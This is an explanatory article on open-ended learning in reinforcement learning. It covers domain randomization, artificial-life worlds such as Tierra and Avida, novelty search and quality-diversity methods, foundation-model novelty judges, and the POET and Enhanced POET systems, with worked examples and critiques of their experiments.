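# Open-ended learning: training agents on environments that the system generates for itself

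## What open-ended learning is and what such a system needs

Open-ended learning is the study of artificial intelligence systems that generate their own problems and learn to solve them. In most machine learning, a person chooses the problem and prepares the data or simulator, and an algorithm then searches for a solution until it finds one or stops improving. An open-ended system can keep training after it masters a problem because it can generate new ones.

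A program that trains a simulated robot to reach the exit of one fixed maze eventually runs out of things to teach it. After enough attempts the robot takes the shortest route every time, and more training changes nothing. Jiang, Rocktäschel and Grefenstette (2022) argue in *General Intelligence Requires Rethinking Exploration* that an agent learns nothing more from a static environment it can already solve, and little from one that is far too hard for it. An open-ended system would make another maze once the robot had mastered the first. *Conceptive Artificial Intelligence* (2014) describes such a program as an "escape artist", which solves mazes and keeps constructing new ones. In that proposal the next maze only has to differ from the mazes explored so far, even if the plan that solved the last one still works. Other designs also require new environments to be harder, and this choice affects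 almost everything else in a system.

Researchers have not settled on a definition of open-endedness, and Zhu and Van Roy (2026) write in *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning* that there is still no coherent one. As a working definition, an open-ended system keeps producing results that are new to an observer and that the observer can still learn from. The observer may be a person or another program.

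### The vocabulary of reinforcement learning

Most of this work relies on reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from the consequences of its own actions and not from worked examples. The program that acts is the agent, and the simulated world it acts in is the environment. At each time step the agent receives an observation, takes an action and gets a reward, which is just a number. Its policy is the rule that turns observations into actions. The policy is usually a neural network, and training consists of adjusting that network. One attempt from start to finish is an episode. The return is the total reward of an episode, normally with later rewards discounted:

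r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here γ is a number no greater than 1, and training tries to raise the average return.

Minqi Jiang's doctoral thesis, *Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds* (2023), describes a type of maze used throughout this research. The grid measures 15 by 15 cells, of which the agent sees only a 5-by-5 patch, and an episode lasts at most 250 steps. The agent is rewarded only for reaching the goal, and the reward is 1 − T/250, where T is the number of steps taken. Reaching the goal in 50 steps therefore earns 0.8, and reaching it in 200 earns 0.2. Because the agent can't see most of the maze, a good policy needs some memory of where the agent has been.

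The free parameters of an environment like this are where the agent starts, where the goal lies, and which cells hold walls. A level is one setting of these parameters, which defines a particular maze. The agent in training is the student, and whatever generates or selects its levels is the teacher. The sequence of levels the student encounters is its curriculum.

An agent can score well on its training levels without learning anything general, a problem called overfitting. For example, it may memorize "left, left, up" for a maze it has trained on a thousand times, then fail in a maze that differs by one wall. In *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019) measured this effect with Procgen, a set of 16 simple video games whose levels are created by an algorithm (procedural generation). They trained agents on sets of 100 to 100,000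 levels and tested them on new levels. In almost every game, the agents overfitted strongly to the small sets, and they needed as many as 10,000 levels to close the gap between training and test scores. In many games, larger sets also raised scores on the training levels themselves, which the researchers attributed to an implicit curriculum created by the variety of levels.

The second experiment by Cobbe and colleagues is more relevant to the fixed maze. Agents played the levels in a fixed order and had to finish each one to reach the next. They became competent at the first several levels but rarely got past the twentieth. When Cobbe and colleagues drew the sequence at random for the test, they found that the agents had learned almost nothing about the game in general, even though the training curve had looked like progress.

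For this reason, researchers mostly judge a student by zero-shot transfer, which is its performance on levels it never saw in training, without any further training.

### Domain randomization and its limits

The simplest way to supply many levels is domain randomization, where each level is drawn from a fixed distribution regardless of what the student can already do. Roboticists adopted it to deal with differences between simulators and real hardware. Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017), in *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, trained a network to locate objects on a table using only simulated pictures. In each picture they randomized the number and shape of distracting objects, the textures of everything in view, the camera's position and angle, the lights and the image noise. The pictures did not look realistic, but if the simulator varies enough, the network may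 handle real images as one more variation. On 480 real webcam images of eight geometric shapes, the detectors located the objects to within about 1.5 centimetres on average.

Tobin and colleagues wanted a network that ignores texture and lighting, and random variation suits that purpose well. It works less well for mazes, because a maze's difficulty comes from its structure. Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, point out that placing blocks uniformly at random seldom produces even a wall. If each cell is blocked independently with probability one quarter, the chance that a given row of 15 cells is solid except for a single gap is 15 × 0.25¹⁴ × 0.75, or about one in 24 million. A student trained on such levels sees many scattered blocks and hardly any corridors.

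The distribution also stays fixed as the student improves. Late in training, the teacher still generates the same share of trivial levels as at the start, so the levels are technically new but the student learns less and less from them. However, domain randomization takes little compute, is easy to implement, and is the natural baseline for any more sophisticated teacher.

### The six parts of an open-ended system

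Every open-ended learning system needs a space of possible problems, a generator that produces candidate problems from it, a rule for which candidates to keep, a learner, a memory of what the system has found so far, and a measure of progress. Jiang and colleagues describe such a system as an outer loop that searches for new training data and an inner loop that trains on the data already collected.

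The space of problems here is the set of all 15-by-15 mazes. Each of the 225 cells is either wall or floor, so there are 2²²⁵ layouts, roughly 5 × 10⁶⁷, even before counting the possible positions of the agent and the goal. No training run will cover them all, yet every one is a small maze with no doors, keys or other agents. As Jiang and colleagues observe, a simulator with adjustable parameters can span a vast space of tasks, but it can only offer experiences within the domain its designers built. In *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)*, Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2019) raise a similar objection to systems that rely on competition alone. The opponents may keep changing, but if the task stays fixed, as it does in Go, the learning stays within that task. The choice of problem space therefore limits what the system can learn, and people usually make that choice by hand.

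The generator could draw mazes at random, as in domain randomization. It could also copy a maze that the student has recently solved and flip a few cells, which tends to yield a maze of similar difficulty. Or it could be a neural network, like the one Dennis and colleagues trained, which places the agent first, then the goal, then one obstacle per step.

Suppose the generator makes 20 candidate mazes by small edits, and the student tries each of them ten times. It succeeds every time on nine mazes, never on six, and sometimes on the other five. A simple rule keeps those five and discards the rest. Such a pass mark is called a minimal criterion, and researchers have built working systems on very lenient ones. Wang and colleagues describe an earlier system by Brant and Stanley that maintained one population of mazes and another of maze-solving networks. A maze could reproduce if at least one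 network solved it, and a network could reproduce if it solved at least one maze.

The six mazes with no successes are hard to interpret. Some may have no route to the goal. Others may be solvable after another hour of training, which would make them what the student needs next. In a maze, an ordinary path-finding program can quickly check whether a route exists. Most environments have no such check, and much of the research on choosing levels develops substitutes for it.

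The student trains on the kept levels by reinforcement learning or some other optimizer. This is the most conventional part of the system and the easiest to replace. Training changes the student's abilities, so the teacher's earlier assessments of the levels are out of date. Some of the five kept mazes are now trivial, and the student may now be able to solve one of the six it failed.

The memory, or archive, holds earlier levels, behaviours or agents. Without it, the generator could cycle forever through the same few designs, because the system would have no record of having produced them before. The archive also preserves stepping stones, which are intermediate results that make later ones reachable. Wang and colleagues stress that a stepping stone may not resemble what it leads to and that nobody can identify it in advance, which is a reason to keep more than seems useful at the time.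 Brant and Stanley's system had no separate archive and used its two current populations as the record.

The student's success rate on its current levels is nearly useless as a measure of progress, because the rule for keeping levels fixes it in advance. If the teacher always serves mazes that the student solves about half the time, the rate stays near one half whether or not the student is improving. Dennis and colleagues instead used two kinds of measure. They tracked the number of blocks and the length of the shortest route in the mazes that the agent solved. They also tested zero-shot transfer to mazes that the teacher had no part in making, including a labyrinth and a grid of sixteen rooms that a person designed to be hard. However, a fixed test can't measure further improvement once the student has mastered it.

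### Why people want such systems

Part of the motivation is that learning systems eventually master the tasks people design for them. Wang and colleagues note that researchers proposed the image-recognition benchmark ImageNet in 2009 and that neural networks began to beat humans on it in 2015. Atari games followed a similar course, and each time somebody had to think of the next challenge. Designing a good range of tasks is also slow and error-prone. Dennis and colleagues give the example of a robot that picks objects out of a warehouse bin, for which a developer would have to anticipate every way that objects can lie on top of one another. Jiang and colleagues argue that the bottleneck in machine learning as a whole has moved from training models to finding data worth training on. Their example is a virtual assistant whose fixed training set becomes outdated as products, events and language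 change.

Some processes do keep producing new problems and solutions. Biological evolution produced both the leaves high on a tree and the giraffe that reaches them, and it has gone on branching for more than a billion years. *Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds* adds human technology and culture as examples, and notes that no artificial system had yet sustained anything comparable. These cases show that such a process is possible, but they are much weaker evidence about which of its features a designer has to copy, or whether it can run on less than a planet's worth of material and time. Some researchers draw a far stronger conclusion, that open-endedness is a path to general intelligence, but the practical case for having a system generate its own tasks does not depend on it.

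### The main lines of work

In *A Definition of Open-Ended Learning for Goal-Conditioned Agents* (2023), Sigaud, Baldassarre and colleagues trace the term's use for intelligent machines to 1969, the earliest use they could find. That source argued that the range of tasks humans can master has no end, so a machine could keep up only by being open-ended itself. Sustained research began in artificial life, the study of lifelike processes in software, where researchers tried to explain why simulated evolution kept settling into a fixed point or a cycle when natural evolution does not. A second line of research, with POET as its best-known system, evolves environments alongside the agents that solve them. Regret-based design, which starts from the work of Dennis and colleagues, favors levels on which the student falls furthest short of what is achievable. In multi-agent competition, other learning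 agents create the challenges, for instance when a team of hiders plays against a team of seekers. DeepMind researchers built a task space so large that a single agent could train across it without, in practical terms, meeting the same game twice. Most recently, researchers have used language models to propose tasks, write the code for new environments, and judge whether a proposed task is interesting enough to be worth learning.

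## Deciding what to reward: artificial life and the search for novelty

Every open-ended system needs a rule for which candidates to keep. The first people to build such systems, who worked in artificial life, tried to do without an explicit one. Natural evolution produced complex organisms with no goal beyond survival and reproduction, so they hoped that programs competing to copy themselves in a simulated world would also evolve into ever more complex organisms.

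### Tierra and Avida

The best known of these worlds is Tierra, which Ray (1991) describes in *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life*. Its organisms are short programs that share a block of memory with room for 60,000 instructions. The programs take turns running, each for a small slice of processor time. Once the memory is about 80 percent full, a routine called the reaper starts deleting programs, usually the oldest and the most error-prone. Ray wrote the first organism by hand, an 80-instruction program that could only copy itself. The simulator flipped about one bit for every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions copied, so offspring sometimes differed from their parents.

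Parasites usually appeared within the first few million executed instructions. A Tierra program finds the parts of its own code by searching memory for short marker patterns. A single flipped bit can turn the marker at the start of the copying routine into the marker for the end of the program. A program with this mutation measures its length as 45 instructions and copies only those, so its offspring have no copying routine. They can still reproduce by running a nearby host's copying routine, which they find when they search for the missing marker, because Tierra prevents programs from overwriting their neighbours' code but not from running it. Ray then saw hosts that resisted the parasites, parasites that got around the resistance, and hyper-parasites that captured the parasites' processor time for their own reproduction, none of which he had designed.

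Lehman and Stanley (2011) report in *Abandoning Objectives* that Tierra and similar worlds all struggled to keep producing novelty. Novelty also slowed in PolyWorld, whose simulated animals developed flocking and foraging. A later world, Geb, passed a statistical test for unbounded evolution but did not approach the diversity of nature. In *How the Strictness of the Minimal Criterion Impacts Open-Ended Evolution*, Soros, Cheney and Stanley (2016) still judged that no existing artificial world could produce an explosion of complexity like the one on Earth.

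Avida, a successor to Tierra, added explicit rewards. Its self-copying programs earned extra processor time for computing logic functions, the hardest of which checks whether two inputs are equal. In *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (2003), Lenski, Ofria and colleagues found that populations often evolved complex functions by building on simpler ones, provided that selection favoured the simpler ones too. No particular intermediate function was essential, and the first programs to perform a complex function differed from their parents by only one or two mutations. But the experimenters wrote the list of rewarded functions knowing that the simple ones could combine into the hard one, and a designer with a more ambitious goal seldom knows the steps in advance.

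### Deception

Evolutionary search keeps a population of candidate solutions, scores each one, and fills the next generation with slightly altered copies of the best. The score, called fitness, normally measures closeness to the goal. Suppose the candidates are neural networks that steer a robot through a maze, and fitness is how near the robot ends up to the exit. If a dead end lies close to the exit, robots that enter it score well, and their descendants end up there too. The real route first leads away from the exit, so a robot that takes the first few turns correctly scores worse and leaves no offspring.

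Lehman and Stanley call a problem like this deceptive. They compare it to a woven finger trap, which tightens when the wearer pulls. The wearer can loosen it only by pushing inward, which seems to make things worse.

In the maze, the researcher does want the robot to end at the exit. The objective is deceptive because closeness to the exit does not reward the stepping stones, which makes it a poor guide to which robots will have successful descendants. In *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives*, Lehman and Stanley argue that this guide becomes less informative as the goal becomes more ambitious. Deception is a different problem from asking for the wrong thing. Digital evolution often satisfies a request literally but in a way that nobody intended, and Lehman and colleagues describe such cases in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*.

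### Novelty search

Lehman and Stanley's alternative removes the goal from the score. Novelty search runs the usual evolutionary loop but scores each candidate by how far its behaviour lies from behaviours already found:

1. Run the candidate and record its behaviour as a list of numbers. For a maze robot, Lehman and Stanley used the coordinates of the place where it finished.
2. Measure the distance from this behaviour to those of the current population and to those in the archive, which holds earlier behaviours that were highly novel when they appeared.
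3. Average the distances to the k nearest neighbours. This average is the novelty score.
4. Let the highest-scoring candidates reproduce, and add a candidate to the archive if its score exceeds a set threshold.

In symbols, with μ₁ to μₖ as the k nearest neighbours of behaviour x:

ρ(x) = (1/k) × [dist(x, μ₁) + dist(x, μ₂) + … + dist(x, μₖ)]

Suppose k is 3, the archive holds robots that finished at (0,0), (1,0), (0,2) and (5,5), and the current population is empty. A robot that finishes at (4,4) lies about 5.66, 5.00, 4.47 and 1.41 from those points. The three smallest distances average 3.63. A robot that finishes at (1,1) lies 1.41, 1.00, 1.41 and 5.66 away, and its score is 1.28. With a threshold of 2, only (4,4) enters the archive. Its arrival makes the surrounding area less rewarding: a robot finishing at (4,5) would have scored 3.94 before and scores 2.33 now. (Lehman and Stanley squared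 the distances in their maze, which widens the gaps but leaves (4,4) ahead of (1,1).)

A search for novelty could easily wander endlessly. Lehman and Stanley are optimistic because a great many different networks produce the same behaviour, and the task limits how many behaviours there are. A two-legged robot can fall over in only so many ways. Once the archive contains them, the robot has to stay upright for a while to do anything new, even though the search does not reward walking itself.

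They tested this with NEAT, an algorithm that starts from small neural networks and adds neurons and connections over the generations. They changed only the score. In a moderately deceptive maze, both scores led to a solution in all 40 runs, but novelty search needed 18,274 evaluations on average and the distance-to-goal score needed 56,334. In a harder maze, where the robot first had to move far away from the goal, novelty search succeeded in 39 of 40 runs. The distance-to-goal score succeeded in only three, about the same as selecting parents at random, which succeeded in four.

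Lehman and Stanley designed that maze to be deceptive, so the result there doesn't show how often novelty search has such an advantage. In their other test, a standard simulated walking problem, novelty search also did better than selecting for distance, but by much less than in the maze. It recorded the position of the robot's centre of mass once per second for 15 seconds. Over 50 runs, its best walkers covered 4.04 metres on average, compared with 2.88 metres for walkers selected for distance. The single best covered 13.7 metres, compared with 6.8.

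### Picbreeder and the case against objectives

A broader argument against objectives comes from Picbreeder, a website where people breed pictures. Users choose the pictures they like from a small set, the software produces mutated offspring, and the process repeats. Users can also publish a picture for others to continue breeding. A network generates each picture by computing every pixel's brightness from its coordinates and its distance from the centre, so one change to the network can make the whole picture symmetrical. Users found pictures of butterflies, cars and a skull. The skull took 74 generations, and its ancestors resembled a crescent, a doughnut and a dish, which users had picked because they liked them.

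Woolley and Stanley (2011), in *On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation*, tried to evolve six Picbreeder images again with the same algorithm and the same kind of network. They replaced the human user with a score for resemblance to the target image, enlarged the population from 15 to 150, and allowed each run 30,000 generations.

| Target | Generations on Picbreeder | Successful runs out of 20 | Average generations when successful |
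|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 1 | 14 | 3,774 |
| Crescent | 12 | 11 | 3,500 |
| Eye | 12 | 1 | 4,840 |
| Warp | 5 | 0 | – |
| Butterfly | 90 | 0 | – |
| Skull | 74 | 0 | – |

Even when runs reached the two simplest targets, the resulting networks had two to four times as much structure as the originals. Woolley and Stanley think this happened because the score rewarded small patches that made part of the picture look right, and the patches accumulated.

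They argue that a more accurate measure of resemblance would do more harm, in reply to the obvious objection that they chose a bad one. The early ancestors of the eye look nothing like an eye, so a more accurate measure would give them even lower scores.

This is persuasive evidence about stepping stones, but the comparison is uneven. Picbreeder's users only had to find some appealing picture, whereas each new run had to find one particular picture that the researchers had chosen afterwards. Woolley and Stanley say that breeding the skull again from scratch is virtually impossible even for a person. The experiment therefore doesn't show that a search without a goal will reach a target chosen in advance. Unlike novelty search, Picbreeder also had a person discarding the dull pictures at every generation.

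### Quality diversity and minimal criteria

Novelty search does not reward improving a solution after finding it. A robot that walks badly scores as high as one that walks well if their gaits are equally new. Quality-diversity algorithms address this by searching for many different behaviours and a good example of each.

MAP-Elites, which Mouret and Clune (2015) introduced in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*, is the simplest of them. The user picks a few features of behaviour and divides their range into a grid of niches. For a walking robot, the features might be step length and step frequency, and dividing each into ten ranges gives 100 niches. The algorithm takes a stored robot, alters it and tests the result. It stores the new robot if its niche is empty or if it walks better than the robot already there, which it replaces. Robots in different niches don't compete, so one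 that shuffles three metres can stay in the grid even if one with a long stride covers ten.

The finished grid is useful in itself. For instance, a robot whose usual gait stops working has a stock of other good gaits to start from. Filling the grid takes many evaluations, however. In *Discovering the Elite Hypervolume by Leveraging Interspecies Correlation*, Vassiliades and Mouret (2018) aim to reduce that number by exploiting what the best solutions in different niches have in common. The grid also limits diversity. Once every niche has an occupant, the algorithm can improve the occupants but can't add a new kind of behaviour unless somebody adds a feature.

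Minimal criterion coevolution avoids measuring behaviour. Lehman and Stanley had suggested that nature works in roughly this way, since an organism can live in any way that lets it reproduce, and novelty accumulates among those that do. *Minimal Criterion Coevolution* (Brant and Stanley, 2017) applied the idea to the mazes and maze-solving networks mentioned earlier. A maze can reproduce if at least one network solves it, and a network can reproduce if it solves at least one maze. Unsolvable mazes and networks that solve nothing die out, while the rest can drift. When a mutated maze is slightly longer but still solvable, new networks can qualify to reproduce by solving it.

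A single run produced a broad range of mazes and solutions. But under this rule, an easy maze that every network solves passes just as well as a hard one that only one network solves, so harder mazes appear only by random drift. POET later combined a similar pass mark with agents that train intensively on each environment.

### Who decides what counts as different

The main objection to novelty search is that it still relies on the designer's judgement, only less visibly. Someone has to decide how to describe behaviour, and in a large enough space of behaviours nearly everything new is worthless. Lehman and Stanley chose to describe behaviour in a maze by finishing position, and that choice drew on knowledge of the task, since solving a maze means finishing in a certain place.

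Their own experiments support part of the objection. When they took away two outer walls of the hard maze, robots could wander off into empty space, and every slightly different direction counted as novel. Novelty search then succeeded in five of 100 runs, and the goal-based score succeeded in two. In another test, they described each robot only by its distance from the goal, which treats robots in different parts of the maze as identical if they are equally far from the goal. The success rate fell from 39 in 40 to 11 in 40.

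Lehman and Stanley reply that the description of behaviour need not be especially good. When they recorded 200 positions along the robot's route, making a space of 400 dimensions, performance did not drop significantly. When they divided the maze into a four-by-four grid, so that only 16 behaviours were distinguishable, the search took about three times as long but still solved the maze. These are strong results for enclosed mazes, where walls rule out most of the useless variety whichever description the designer picks, but they are little evidence about spaces without walls. Lehman and Stanley accept that novelty search may not suit sorting data into categories, which lacks the physical limits of a maze or a walking robot. They also point out that a maze robot could keep finishing in new spots forever without doing anything people find interesting.

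### Foundation models as the judge

Recent artificial-life research uses foundation models, which are large neural networks trained on broad data, to measure novelty. *Automating the Search for Artificial Life with Foundation Models* (Kumar, Lu and colleagues, 2024) mainly uses CLIP, which turns pictures and text into lists of numbers, with similar lists for a picture and a description that fits it. The method assumes that two pictures a person would find alike also get similar lists, so the distance between lists can stand in for human judgement of novelty.

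Their system, ASAL, searches over the rules of a simulated world. In one mode it looks for a world that matches a written prompt. Given the prompts "one cell" and then "two cells", for example, it found a rule under which a cell copies itself. In another mode it collects worlds that look as different from each other as possible. The third mode looks for a single world that keeps changing. If z(T) is CLIP's list of numbers for the picture at time T, ASAL searches for the rules that minimize

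the average over T of [the largest similarity between z(T) and any earlier z(T′)]

This is close to a novelty score with one nearest neighbour, where the archive is the world's own past.

Kumar and colleagues tested this third mode on relatives of Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die according to how many of their eight neighbours are alive. A rule specifies what happens to a live cell and to a dead cell for each count from zero to eight, which makes 18 yes-or-no choices. They scored all 262,144 possible rules, and the Game of Life, long famous for its variety, ranked in the top 5 percent. That is reassuring, but the top 5 percent contains about 13,000 rules, so the score narrows the search only roughly.

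When Kumar and colleagues replaced CLIP with raw pixel comparisons in the search for varied worlds, the results looked clearly less diverse to a human eye. A second image model, DINOv2, did nearly as well as CLIP. The researchers did not run the search for lasting novelty on Boids, a model of flocking, or on Lenia, a smooth version of the Game of Life, because early trials suggested that novelty was hard to sustain there. They also left out worlds whose rules are neural networks, suspecting that these could produce almost any image without meaningful structure. This is the same problem as in the maze without outer walls, and a better way of comparing images did not solve it.

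Later projects give people more influence over the search. *Guiding Evolution of Artificial Life Using Vision-Language Models* (2025) builds on how ASAL matches worlds to prompts. In *Participatory Evolution of Artificial Life Systems via Semantic Feedback* (2025), a user's written prompts set how a simulated swarm first behaves and the direction in which it evolves, and the user can keep adding prompts as the swarm changes.

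## Growing environments together with the agents that solve them: POET

In Brant and Stanley's system, mazes became harder only by drift, because the system kept a new maze only if some network could already solve it. The Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET), which Wang and colleagues built at Uber AI Labs in 2019, also keeps problems that no agent can solve yet, as long as an agent already makes some progress on them. It then trains an agent on each problem it keeps.

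### The walker and its obstacle courses

The agents control a two-legged robot in a two-dimensional simulator. Four motors move its hips and knees. Ten rangefinders measure the terrain, and 14 other readings cover such things as speed, joint positions and whether each leg touches the ground. A neural network with two hidden layers of 40 units turns these 24 numbers into four motor commands. At each time step the robot earns

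130 × (distance moved forward) − 5 × (change in hull angle) − 0.00035 × (torque applied)

unless it falls, which costs 100 points and ends the episode. Otherwise the episode ends at the finish line or after 2,000 steps. Wang and colleagues call a course solved when the robot reaches the far end with a score of at least 230. They chose that mark by observation, as one that only a reasonably efficient walker reaches.

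The courses contain gaps, stumps, stairs and rough ground. POET represents each course as a short list of numbers, such as the smallest and largest gap width, plus a random seed that fixes the exact layout. When gaps first appear, their widths range from 0 to 0.8, and later mutations move those limits up or down by 0.4, to a maximum of 10. Papers on POET call each course an environment, although the usual term is a level.

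### The POET loop

POET starts with flat ground and a network with random weights. It maintains a list of pairs, each made up of a course and the agent that trains on it, and the main 2019 runs had room for 20 active pairs. At regular intervals it creates new courses:

1. A course can reproduce if its own agent scores at least 200 on it, which generally means that the agent can reach the end.
2. POET picks eligible parents at random and changes their parameters until it has 512 children. Each child receives a copy of its parent's agent.
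3. It runs the copied agent on the child course and discards the child if the score is below 50 or above 300.
4. It ranks the remaining children by novelty score, comparing each child's parameters with those of its five nearest neighbours among the courses admitted so far.
5. Starting with the most novel child, it tries all the current agents on the course and gives the course the best one. If the score is still between 50 and 300, the course joins the list. POET stops once it has admitted a set number of children, and it removes the oldest pairs if the list is too long. The removed courses stay in an archive, so they still count when it measures novelty.

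Suppose an agent scores 260 on a course with gaps up to 2 units wide. A child course has gaps up to 2.4 units wide, and a copy of the agent scores 120 on it. POET can keep this child course and train the copy on it. If another mutation adds stumps so high that the agent falls at once, the agent scores far below 50, so POET discards the course.

Wang and colleagues describe step 4 in two ways. In their supplement they rank the children by novelty, but in the main text POET admits the lowest-scoring children when too many pass. Anyone rebuilding the system has to choose between them. Ranking by novelty favours variety, while taking the lowest scores makes the courses harder more quickly.

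Each agent trains on its own course throughout. The 2019 system uses evolution strategies, a method that makes many randomly altered copies of a network, scores them all, and shifts the original's weights towards the alterations that scored well. If θ stands for the weights, ε₁ to εₙ for the random alterations, σ for their size, E for the score on the course and α for the learning rate, one training step is

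θ ← θ + α × (1/nσ) × [E(θ + σε₁)ε₁ + … + E(θ + σεₙ)εₙ]

with n equal to 512.

The last part of the loop is agent transfer, in which POET periodically tests every agent on every other agent's course, both unchanged and after one training step on that course. With 20 pairs, each course has 19 visiting agents and therefore 38 candidates. If the best candidate outscores the course's current agent, POET replaces the current agent with a copy of that candidate. The visiting agent also stays on its original course.

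In one run, training on a course with stumps led to better walking on flat ground. The agent on the flat course had learned to shuffle forward in a crouch. At iteration 400, POET generated a child of this course with small stumps, and a copy of the agent kept tripping over them for several hundred iterations before it learned to stand up and jump. At iteration 1,175, this upright agent transferred back to the flat course, where it replaced the croucher and kept improving its gait. Wang and colleagues also trained the croucher on flat ground for 3,000 iterations without transfer. It never stood up and scored 309, while the upright walker scored 349 with the same amount of training.

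### What the 2019 experiments found

Wang and colleagues first checked whether POET's optimizer alone could solve the courses that POET had generated. They ran POET with one type of obstacle at a time and took a hard course from each run. They then trained new agents from scratch on each course, making five attempts of up to 16,000 training steps each. The best scores were 17.9 on wide gaps, 39.6 on rough ground and 13.6 on high stumps, while POET's agents had scored above 230 on all three. The new agents typically walked up to a difficult obstacle and stood still until time ran out, which avoided the penalty for falling.

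These differences are too large to be luck in the five control runs. However, Wang and colleagues chose courses that POET had already solved, so POET could not fail the test. They also had only one POET score per course to compare with the five control runs, and their statistical test assumed that other POET scores would centre on it. A test that POET could fail would fix a hard course in advance and count how often POET reached and solved it. They acknowledge that POET can't guarantee reaching a particular target, and they present the comparison as a way to analyse a system that has no set target. The comparison is good evidence that some courses are much easier to solve by way of other courses, but it doesn't measure how reliably POET finds such a route.

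Their next control was a conventional curriculum. It began with flat ground and raised the obstacle parameters a small step towards a target course each time the agent scored 200. Wang and colleagues graded the target courses by how many of three conditions they met: stumps up to at least 2.4 units high, gaps up to at least 6 wide, and roughness of at least 4.5. The standard hard version of the walker problem uses 2, 3 and 1 for these values. A course that met one condition was "challenging", two made it "very challenging" and three "extremely challenging". Agents trained with the curriculum often solved the challenging courses but failed on the two harder grades.

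Each curriculum run had as many training steps as POET used on the target course and its direct line of ancestors. This is a reasonable way to compare the two methods, but it leaves out the steps POET used on the rest of the population, which someone who wanted only that one course solved would also have to run. A full POET run took about 10 days on 256 processor cores, or roughly 61,000 core-hours.

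In each of three runs, POET made about 19,000 attempts to replace agents by transfer, and between 49 and 54 percent of them succeeded. To test whether transfer was necessary, the researchers repeated the three runs without it. These runs solved no extremely challenging courses. According to one figure caption, they did not generate any either, which is plausible because a course can reproduce only once its agent does well. So the runs may have stalled before they ever attempted a course that hard.

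Wang and colleagues also sampled 3,000 possible courses and measured how far each lay from the nearest hard course that a run had solved. POET covered the space better with transfer, and they report a p-value below 2.2 × 10⁻¹⁶. But a p-value that small is only possible if each sampled course counts as a separate observation, and there were only three runs of each kind. It is more convincing that none of the three control runs had any extremely challenging courses.

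### The objection to thresholds and waste

Dennis and colleagues, who developed the regret-based method PAIRED, object to how much work POET throws away. They point out that it generates many environments, tests all its agents in them, and discards environments using a hand-set reward threshold. POET does make 512 children at a time for a list of 20 pairs, so it has to reject nearly all of them. The thresholds of 50, 200 and 300 also only make sense for this walker's reward, so anyone working in another domain would have to find new ones.

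Dennis and colleagues also tried to compare the methods on mazes. Their closest approximation of POET drew agents and level designers from two populations and rewarded the designers for lowering the agents' scores. It did about as well as domain randomization. This is weak evidence against POET because the approximation, as they describe it, had no minimum score for rejecting levels that are far too hard. They say a direct comparison is challenging because many parts of POET are specific to the walker.

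Results on the walker courses are stronger evidence that POET is wasteful. *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* (2022) reports that ACCEL, a later method that edits levels, solved many walker courses of comparable difficulty with less than 0.5 percent of the simulated steps that POET used. Solving the hard courses therefore does not require POET's large population, though it may require some kind of curriculum.

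### Enhanced POET

The original system measures a course's novelty using the same hand-picked numbers it uses to build the course. Two courses can have quite different numbers and still require the same skill, and the numbers cover only the obstacles the designers thought of. *Enhanced POET* (Wang, Lehman and colleagues, 2020) changed the novelty measure, the transfer test and the way the system generates terrain.

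The new measure compares courses by how they rank the agents. An agent that walks with one leg raised may come last on flat ground, where this gait wastes energy, but first on a course full of stumps. Wang and colleagues reason that a course which changes the ranking probably poses a new kind of challenge. They call the measure PATA-EC, short for "Performance of All Transferred Agents Environment Characterization". To calculate it, POET runs all current and archived agents on the course and clips very low and very high scores, which removes differences among agents that fail outright and among those that are already competent. It then converts the scores to evenly spaced ranks, from −0.5 for the worst agent to 0.5 for the best. The distance between two courses is the straight-line distance between their lists of ranks.

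Here are made-up scores for five agents on two courses:

| Agent | Score on flat ground | Rank value | Score among stumps | Rank value | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 290 | 0.5 | 60 | −0.5 | 1 |
| B | 260 | 0.25 | 90 | −0.25 | 0.5 |
| C | 230 | 0 | 130 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 200 | −0.25 | 170 | 0.25 | −0.5 |
| E | 150 | −0.5 | 220 | 0.5 | −1 |

The squared differences add up to 1 + 0.25 + 0 + 0.25 + 1 = 2.5, so the distance is √2.5, or about 1.58. This is the largest possible distance for five agents without ties, since the two courses rank them in exact reverse. If a third course had the same ranking as flat ground except that A and B were swapped, its distance from flat ground would be √(0.25² + 0.25²), or about 0.35. If every agent scored 30 points lower on a fourth course but the order stayed the same, the distance would be zero. POET still needs its pass mark because the distance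 doesn't reflect changes in difficulty that affect all agents alike.

PATA-EC requires no knowledge of gaps or stumps, but on the original courses POET needed 82.4 percent more computation with it than with the hand-designed measure to reach the same variety and difficulty. Wang and colleagues consider the extra computation reasonable because the hand-designed measure was made for exactly those courses and would not work on other kinds of terrain.

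The stricter transfer test deals with noise. An agent's score goes up and down from one training step to the next, and under the old rule a visitor could replace it during a dip. Suppose the last five scores of the agent on a course are 236, 251, 240, 247 and 238. A visitor that scored 242 would have replaced it under the old rule, which only compared the visitor with the latest score, 238. Under the new rule, the visitor has to beat 251, the best of the five, both before and after a training step on the new course. If it fails the first time, POET skips the training step.

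With this rule, the share of successful replacements fell from about 50 percent to 22 percent. POET reached environments of the same difficulty and similar variety with about 80 percent of the computation, so many of the successful transfers in 2019 had probably been false positives. Transfer still mattered, and so did the training step, since a version without it performed poorly.

Enhanced POET generates terrain with a small neural network that takes a horizontal position and returns the height of the ground there. NEAT, the algorithm from the novelty search experiments, grows these networks over time. Early courses are mostly flat or sloping, and later ones have irregular shapes that the original parameters could not describe. PATA-EC makes this encoding practical, because there is no obvious way to tell from two terrain networks how different their courses will be for a walker.

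Wang and colleagues ran the new system five times, for 60,000 iterations with 40 active pairs. One run took about 12 days on 750 cores, or some 216,000 core-hours. They chose three target courses from each run, taking the one with the lowest initial score from each of the earliest, middle and latest parts. They tried to solve these 15 targets directly and with a curriculum that raised flat ground to the target's full height in steps of 2 percent. This time they used a second optimizer, PPO, as well as evolution strategies, and the computation allowed for each control included the amount POET used for transfer attempts. The controls could solve early targets, but neither optimizer solved any late target directly, and the curriculum also did significantly worse than POET on late targets.

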